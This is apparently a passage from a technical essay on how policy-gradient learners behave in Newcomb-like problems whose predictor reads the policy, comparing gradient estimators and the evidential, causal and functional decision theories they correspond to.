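Here Q is 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing. The ∇π_θ term contributes −5 per unit of p, and the ∇Q term contributes +10 because both values rise by 10. Ordinary actor-critic methods leave out the ∇Q term, so replacing the critic without changing the actor's update would leave the bias in place. Faccio and colleagues include this term in one of their updates for a different reason, to correct a bias in learning from data collected by other policies.

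Neither group tested its critic in an environment that reads the policy, so the application to predictors is an inference from how the method works. The critic needs returns from a wide enough range of policies, measured after the environment has responded to each one. With a large network, the training policies will leave most directions in θ unexplored, and the critic's slope in those directions is a guess. Describing policies by their action probabilities reduces this problem, but the critic would then miss any response to other features of θ. For example, two networks with identical behaviour could receive different boxes, but the critic would assign them the same value.

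### Perturbing the whole policy

One can also skip the critic and measure the slope directly. Chen and Huang take the current policy π, move it a short distance δ in a random direction u, and measure its value. They then move it the same distance in the opposite direction and measure again. With N such pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (d/2Nδ) Σ_i [V(π + δu_i) − V(π − δu_i)] u_i

where V is the value of a policy in the environment that this policy brings about, and d is the number of probabilities that can vary independently. With S states and A actions, d is S(A − 1). Each direction has length 1, and its entries add up to zero in every state so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

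In Newcomb's problem d is 1, and the only choice is whether to raise or lower p. If the perturbations take p from 0.5 to 0.6 and to 0.4, the values are 8 and 7, and the slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = +5. The method deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, and records the result, without using individual actions or separating the two channels through which θ works.

Their algorithm then takes a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves the current policy a fraction β of the way towards a target policy. In each state, the target policy takes the action with the highest entry in ĝ almost always and every other action with a small probability Δ. With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, p goes from 0.5 to 0.549, and repeated steps take it to 0.99, where expected reward is 9.95. Keeping every probability above Δ leaves room for the perturbations.

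Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm can get within any ε of the performatively optimal policy, a guarantee that Basu and colleagues' theorems don't provide. The proof uses an objective with an entropy bonus of weight λ, and it assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. The bonus must also be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Without that last condition, the theorem guarantees only a policy at which following the full gradient would bring almost no improvement.

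Their setting has rewards between 0 and 1, so applying their condition to Newcomb's problem means dividing all payoffs by 15. For a single decision, the condition then requires a bonus strength λ of at least about 3.8. At that strength, the best policy for the objective with the bonus has p of about 0.52, which only slightly favors one-boxing, and an expected reward of 7.6 in the original units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Expected reward in this problem is linear in p, so the algorithm would also work with a much smaller bonus and get much closer to always one-boxing.

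The algorithm needs many trials. The number of policy evaluations required to guarantee an error of ε grows roughly like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation is an average over many decisions. In Newcomb's problem, with 1,000 decisions for each of the two policies, perturbing p by 0.1 either way gives a slope of 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.2. With perturbations of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 12.5. Larger perturbations reduce the noise, but they also average over any curvature in J.

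Larger tasks make this worse. With 100 states and four actions, d is 300, so one pair of trials measures the slope along only one of 300 independent directions. Chen and Huang perturb a table of probabilities, so their guarantee doesn't cover the weights of a neural network. They tested the algorithm in a small simulation, where it reached higher values than repeated retraining, both with and without the entropy bonus.

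The predictor must also respond to each trial policy separately. Suppose a company tests p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 on alternate days, and the predictor responds only to the average, 0.5. The box is then full half the time on both kinds of day. The agent earns 8 at p = 0.4 and 7 at p = 0.6, so the measured slope is −5. Bell and colleagues' car company makes this mistake when it chooses a driving style at random each morning. To measure the full gradient, it would have to run each style for long enough, or in a separate enough place, for other drivers to learn which one they are facing. The same requirement applies to the data for a policy-conditioned critic and to estimates from past deployments.

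### What happens with a threshold predictor

These methods differ more clearly when the predictor fills the box only if p is above one half. Expected reward then jumps by 10 points at one half, but its derivative is −5 on both sides, so computing the derivative exactly does not help. A method that compares policies some distance apart may detect the jump.

| Method | Slope at p = 0.3 | Slope at p = 0.45 |
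|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative of the known predictor | −5 | −5 |
| Response estimated from a previous deployment at p + 0.01 | −5 | −5 |
| Perturbing p by 0.1 in both directions | −5 | +45 |
| Straight line fitted to returns at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | +15 | +15 |

Perturbations of 0.1 detect the jump whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that starts in this range and takes small steps moves up to about 0.6, where it earns 12. One that starts below 0.4 still drifts down towards two-boxing. With perturbations of 0.2, learners that start between 0.3 and 0.4 would also move up, but they would then settle near 0.7 and earn 11.5.

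The straight line fits J poorly, since the true returns at the four policies are 4, 3, 12 and 11. Even so, following it takes the learner all the way to one-boxing, which earns 10. A more flexible critic would fit the jump more accurately, but its slope would be close to −5 everywhere except near one half. The critic that is too crude to represent the threshold therefore works better here, at least for a learner that starts far below it.

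Estimating the predictor's response from past deployments helps only when two of them fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A learner that starts above one half drifts down until it crosses. If it moves from 0.51 to 0.49, the box goes from always full to always empty, which gives an estimated slope of 50. If the learner remembers the value of a full box from earlier deployments, the next update moves it sharply back up. A learner that starts below one half never crosses, so it never observes that the box's contents depend on its policy.

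The threshold can arise by itself when the counterpart has its own goals. If a predictor must answer yes or no and maximizes its accuracy, its best response is to fill the box whenever p is above one half. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* notes that best responses in games are often discontinuous in this way. The implicit gradient fails here because the predictor's reward is linear in q, so the formula would divide by zero.

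LOLA can do better while such a predictor is still learning. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, a gradient step changes q by η(2p − 1), and the agent's slope is 20η − 5, which is positive when η is above one quarter. Once the predictor has settled at q = 0, if p is below one half, a small change in p doesn't move q, and the slope is −5 again.

The outcome for a learner far below the threshold depends on whether it ever tries a policy above the threshold, and no estimate of the local slope will lead it to try one.

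## Which decision theory does a policy-gradient learner follow?

All these repairs assume that the missing term should be included. A causal decision theorist might question that, since two-boxing earns 5 more whatever the box contains. Some people say a reward-driven learner follows evidential decision theory, some say causal, and others say it depends on whether the learner assigns values to actions or to whole policies. Much of this disagreement goes away once one specifies what the learner compares and what the predictor reads.

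### Doing what has worked

The law of effect is the rule of repeating whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues that an agent that applies this rule to a series of Newcomb-like problems will behave as evidential decision theory recommends. He calls the result trivial to prove. The two theories differ only in the probability they give to the box's contents, o, as the formulas in Everitt, Leike and Hutter's *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018) show:

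Evidential value of a = Σ_o P(o | a) R(a, o)

Causal value of a = Σ_o P(o) R(a, o)

An agent that averages its past rewards for one-boxing estimates the first quantity, because each of those rewards depended on what the box contained when the agent one-boxed. REINFORCE does something similar. With two actions, its average update per unit of p is the average reward after one action minus the average reward after the other. Finnveden agrees with Oesterheld, in a comment on his own post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), that model-free reinforcement learning arrives at the evidential policy in most or all situations.

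But the result depends on which past cases are averaged. Suppose two agents face the sampling predictor equally often, one with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.1.

| Record | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with p = 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| Agent with p = 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Both agents together | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in each agent's own record, but one-boxing is better by 1.4 in the combined record, because most of the one-boxing comes from the agent whose box is usually full. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An agent that applies the law of effect to the combined record will one-box. REINFORCE samples each batch from a single θ, so each batch is like one of the first two rows, and it learns to two-box.

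### Randomness as an experiment

The opposing view is that a learner that tries actions at random is running an experiment, and experiments measure causes. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes reinforcement learning as causal in the sense that nothing in the learner's model causes its actions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains how an experimenter could measure the quantity that causal decision theory needs, by assigning actions at random to similar agents and recording what they receive. This works only if the predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignments.

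On this view, online learners, which sample their own actions, follow causal decision theory. Offline learners, which learn from logs of other agents' behaviour, follow evidential decision theory, because their data can contain correlations like the one in the combined record.

The evidential and causal descriptions seem to conflict over randomisation, which Oesterheld (2018) discusses separately in *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem*. The argument for a score-function learner facing a predictor that reads θ is as follows.

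1. On average, the update compares the rewards that follow each action under the current policy.
2. The agent draws its action with private randomness, which nothing else in the world can read.
3. Once the policy is given, the action therefore carries no further information about the forecast. The box is full with probability p after one-boxing and also after two-boxing.
4. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it then give the same average rewards.
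5. Two-boxing pays 5 more when the chance of a full box is the same for both actions, so the learner moves towards two-boxing.

Philosophers would say that the policy "screens off" the forecast from the action. If premise 2 holds, the learner makes an evidential comparison and gets the causal answer, so either label is correct, depending on whether it describes the calculation or the result.

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a graph with arrows from the policy to the action and the forecast, and from both to the payoff. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action. Causal decision theory sets the action and cuts the arrow from the policy to the action. Functional decision theory sets the policy, which affects the payoff through both the action and the forecast. The score-function estimator conditions on the action with the policy known, while the full gradient measures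 the effect of setting the policy.

In this graph, a randomising policy is a fixed rule that observes a source of randomness before it acts. If the predictor can also read that source, the action and forecast have a second link that remains even when the policy is known, so premise 2 is false. If the predictor replays the agent using its current parameters and seed, the learner's comparison favours one-boxing by 5. An intervention on the action alone would still favour two-boxing by 5, so only the evidential description fits the learner here.

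Evidential decision theory also describes the learner when the predictor has the right seed but an old copy of the parameters. The learner then credits one-boxing for the full box, although neither its action nor its policy can influence what the box contains. Critics of evidential decision theory accuse it of this mistake.

Kosoy's predictions about reinforcement learning follow the same division. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Kosoy expects any reinforcement learner to learn to one-box, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The learner comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, even though it doesn't physically cause this. But if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, Kosoy expects two-boxing. Kosoy adds that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. An agent would also struggle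 to learn from experience that a predictor responds to its probabilities, according to Kosoy.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used a similar screening-off argument in the early 1980s to defend evidential decision theory. Everitt and colleagues describe the kind of case Eells and Jeffrey had to address. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them unwell. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant but would also be evidence that you have the parasite, so evidential decision theory seems to imply that you shouldn't pet it, even though not petting it wouldn't cure you.

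According to the tickle defence, the parasite works by making you want to pet the kitten, and you can notice this desire. Once you have taken it into account, petting the kitten gives you no further evidence about whether you have the parasite, so you have no reason to avoid it. Eells extended the idea to an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts your choice from these and you know them too, your choice adds no evidence about what is in the box. Evidential decision theory then recommends two-boxing, as causal decision theory does.

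In a policy-gradient learner, θ takes the place of the tickle. Suppose the parasite affects behaviour by shifting θ, and petting is worth 1. Among actions drawn from one θ, petting is no evidence of infection, so the estimator averages +1 per unit of petting probability. That is also the full gradient, because changing θ doesn't remove the parasite. In Newcomb's problem, θ also screens off the action from the box's contents, but the estimator's −5 isn't the full gradient, because changing θ changes those contents. Knowing that θ screens off the action is therefore enough to work out what the estimator will compute, but not whether a term is missing.

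Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether deliberation leads an evidential agent to two-box. As the agent deliberates, it raises its own probability that it will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, a rule that Huttegger names after the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The average REINFORCE update follows the same rule, with actual probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs about what it will do.

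With boxes worth 5 and 10, one-boxing has the higher evidential value if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.5. Skyrms assumed that this gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, and showed that deliberation can then stall. Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of two-boxing. At even odds the gap is 0.8, so the agent moves towards one-boxing until x falls to about 0.19. There the gap is 0.5 and the two acts have equal evidential value, so the agent stops deliberating without settling on either act.

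Huttegger thinks an agent in that position has no reason to stop deliberating, because it could still learn more about its own inclinations. In his model, the gap between the probability of a one-box prediction given one-boxing and given two-boxing keeps closing even when the acts look equally good, and the agent always ends up two-boxing. For a policy-gradient learner with private randomness, this gap is zero from the start. If the predictor reads the sampled action with probability m and otherwise draws its own sample from the policy, the gap is m, and learning cannot close it. Huttegger allows an exception for predictors that know more about how an agent decides than the agent does, and a predictor with the agent's random seed is one of these.

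Huttegger discusses another objection from David Lewis. Something besides an agent's beliefs and desires may influence its choices, and then knowing its beliefs and desires doesn't screen anything off. A learner has the corresponding problem if a parasite affects its actions without going through θ. Suppose petting a kitten gives a reward of 1, infection reduces reward by 10, and one host in five is infected. Infected hosts always pet the kitten, regardless of their policy. If the policy's probability of petting is one half, a third of all petting comes from infected hosts, and the average reward is about −2.3 after petting and 0 after not petting. A learner that treats every recorded action as a draw from its own policy will learn not to pet kittens, although healthy hosts would get more reward by petting them.

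*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) notes that the tickle defence also fails when the correlation is perfect. If an infallible informant tells you that either you are infected and will pet the kitten, or you are healthy and won't, self-knowledge cannot remove the correlation between infection and petting.

### Valuing actions or valuing policies

Bell and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their results with earlier ones. In most previous work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, the learner assigns values to whole policies and converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues study learners that also select policies but assign values to actions.

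REINFORCE gives credit to sampled actions, as Bell and colleagues' value-based learners do, even though the name "policy gradient" suggests that it values policies. Chen and Huang's perturbation method compares the returns of whole policies, as do critics that take the policy as input, so both can learn to one-box.

Valuing policies doesn't settle whether a learner is evidential or causal, though, because a policy, like an action, can be correlated with a return it doesn't cause. Suppose infected hosts have policies that pet kittens 80 per cent of the time and healthy hosts have policies that pet them 20 per cent of the time, with the same payoffs as before. In a log of many hosts, the infected hosts' policies average a return of −9.2 and the healthy hosts' policies average 0.2. A critic fitted to this log would assign higher values to policies that pet less. If the policies were set at random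 instead, the average return would rise by 1 per unit of the probability of petting. Finding the causal effect of a policy requires varying θ oneself, as Chen and Huang do.

Nor does following the full gradient make a learner evidential. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if it predicts that you will take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, since you can see what they contain. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the full one, because it evaluates the policy without conditioning on what the agent has seen. Let p be the probability of one-boxing on seeing a full box, let the box be full with probability p, and let the agent always take both boxes when the second is empty. Then

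J = p(15 − 5p) + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p − 5p²

The slope is 10 − 10p, so the full gradient leads to one-boxing, which agrees with functional decision theory and disagrees with the other two theories. The REINFORCE estimate averages −5p, so it leads to two-boxing.

Casper argues that the decision theory a reinforcement learner acquires depends on how its updates are computed, and that crediting actions with the whole episode's reward produces this kind of commitment to a policy. That is right when the episode's rewards depend on the sampled action, as when a predictor with the agent's seed pays in advance for a later refusal. Crediting the whole episode's reward doesn't help in the transparent problem just described, because the episode contains only one choice and its total reward is still 5 higher after two-boxing.

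The source of the reward can matter as much as the learning rule. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose reward is an overseer's estimate of how well things went. The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees the money, but the overseer's theory does if the overseer sees only the action. Suppose the overseer knows only that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. An evidential overseer would score one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 6. A causal overseer who thought the box equally likely to be full or empty would score them at 5 and 10. Either way, the reward depends only on the action, so REINFORCE has no missing term and learns whatever the overseer's theory recommends, even if the real predictor reads θ. Oesterheld left open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement-learning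 algorithms.

### Credit without a model

Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. Learning to predict is comparatively easy because the outcome shows which way the prediction should have moved, whereas a reward doesn't show what a different action would have earned. Demski calls this the gradient gap and conjectures that a learner can cross it only with some kind of model, such as an actor-critic method's critic or the assumption that rewards in one episode don't depend on actions in another.

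Commenters offered policy-gradient methods as a counterexample, and Demski accepts much of this in a revised version of the essay. REINFORCE can credit each reward to every earlier action without knowing which ones caused it, and the undeserved credit averages out. The learner doesn't strictly need episodes either. It can give an action less credit for rewards that arrive later, and one can read this discount as the weight it places on later rewards rather than as a claim about which actions caused them.

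Two assumptions remain on Demski's list. The first is that the learner meets similar situations repeatedly, since otherwise the noise won't cancel. The second is that later actions are never responsible for earlier rewards. Demski calls this obvious and is happy to grant it, but a predictor that gives the reward before the action violates it.

A predictor that reads θ exposes another assumption, that every reward the learner could improve is due to some action it took. In Newcomb's problem, a rise in p makes the box fuller, whichever action the agent then draws. If the learner credits its action with a share of a full box's value, that credit averages zero, as the effect of tampering does under decoupled approval. The averaging that removes undeserved credit therefore also removes the effect of θ on the box from the expected update. REINFORCE needs no model of how actions lead to rewards,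 but it still assumes that the environment responds only to actions. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualism. It treats the agent as separate from its environment, which has no information about the agent except its actions.

### Whether the learner makes a mistake

A two-boxer can defend the estimator because the partial gradient holds the contents of the box fixed, as causal decision theory does when comparing acts. On this view, the estimator evaluates the act correctly, and one-boxers earn more on average only because of their disposition. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of the philosophers who responded favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent favoured one-boxing.

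Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) doubt that the charge is fair. They reason that if you want to know how much you will get by one-boxing, you should consider only the cases in which you one-box, and in those cases the box is probably full.

The two-boxer can add that always two-boxing is ratifiable, unlike always one-boxing. Some philosophers require any rational decision to be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues note that decision theorists still dispute this requirement, and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors shows how much reward an agent can lose by meeting it.

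One-boxers answer that training shapes the agent's disposition. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, the arrow from policy to forecast is an ordinary causal one, so someone who sets θ before the predictor reads it influences what is in the box. They note that a version of causal decision theory that chooses a policy in advance would one-box even in the transparent problem, without any unusual notion of causation. Casper judges decision theories by whether an agent would want to commit to them beforehand, but concedes that not everyone accepts this standard. The standard is relevant here because training is close to making such a commitment.

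This answer seems right about training, and a two-boxer can accept it without changing their view of the act. When causal decision theory is applied to the choice of θ, it requires the missing term. The estimator is correct about the act, but REINFORCE uses it to estimate ∇J, and it is biased for that purpose. The defence of two-boxing justifies the update only if the predictor will not read θ again.

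Demski and Kosoy disagree about a case close to that one, in which an agent cares so little about later rounds that the immediate gain from two-boxing outweighs them. Kosoy thinks such an agent should two-box. Demski replies that a predictor might study the agent's code before the first round, in which case an agent that was going to one-box would do better even in that round. Kosoy responds that the agent would need to learn somehow that predictors are reliable at a first meeting, and that if it learned this by meeting many of them, it would also learn that one-boxing makes them cooperate. Kosoy's argument holds for predictors whose forecasts track the agent's actual choices. But a REINFORCE learner that met a long series of predictors reading only θ would find two-boxing better by 5 under every policy it tried.
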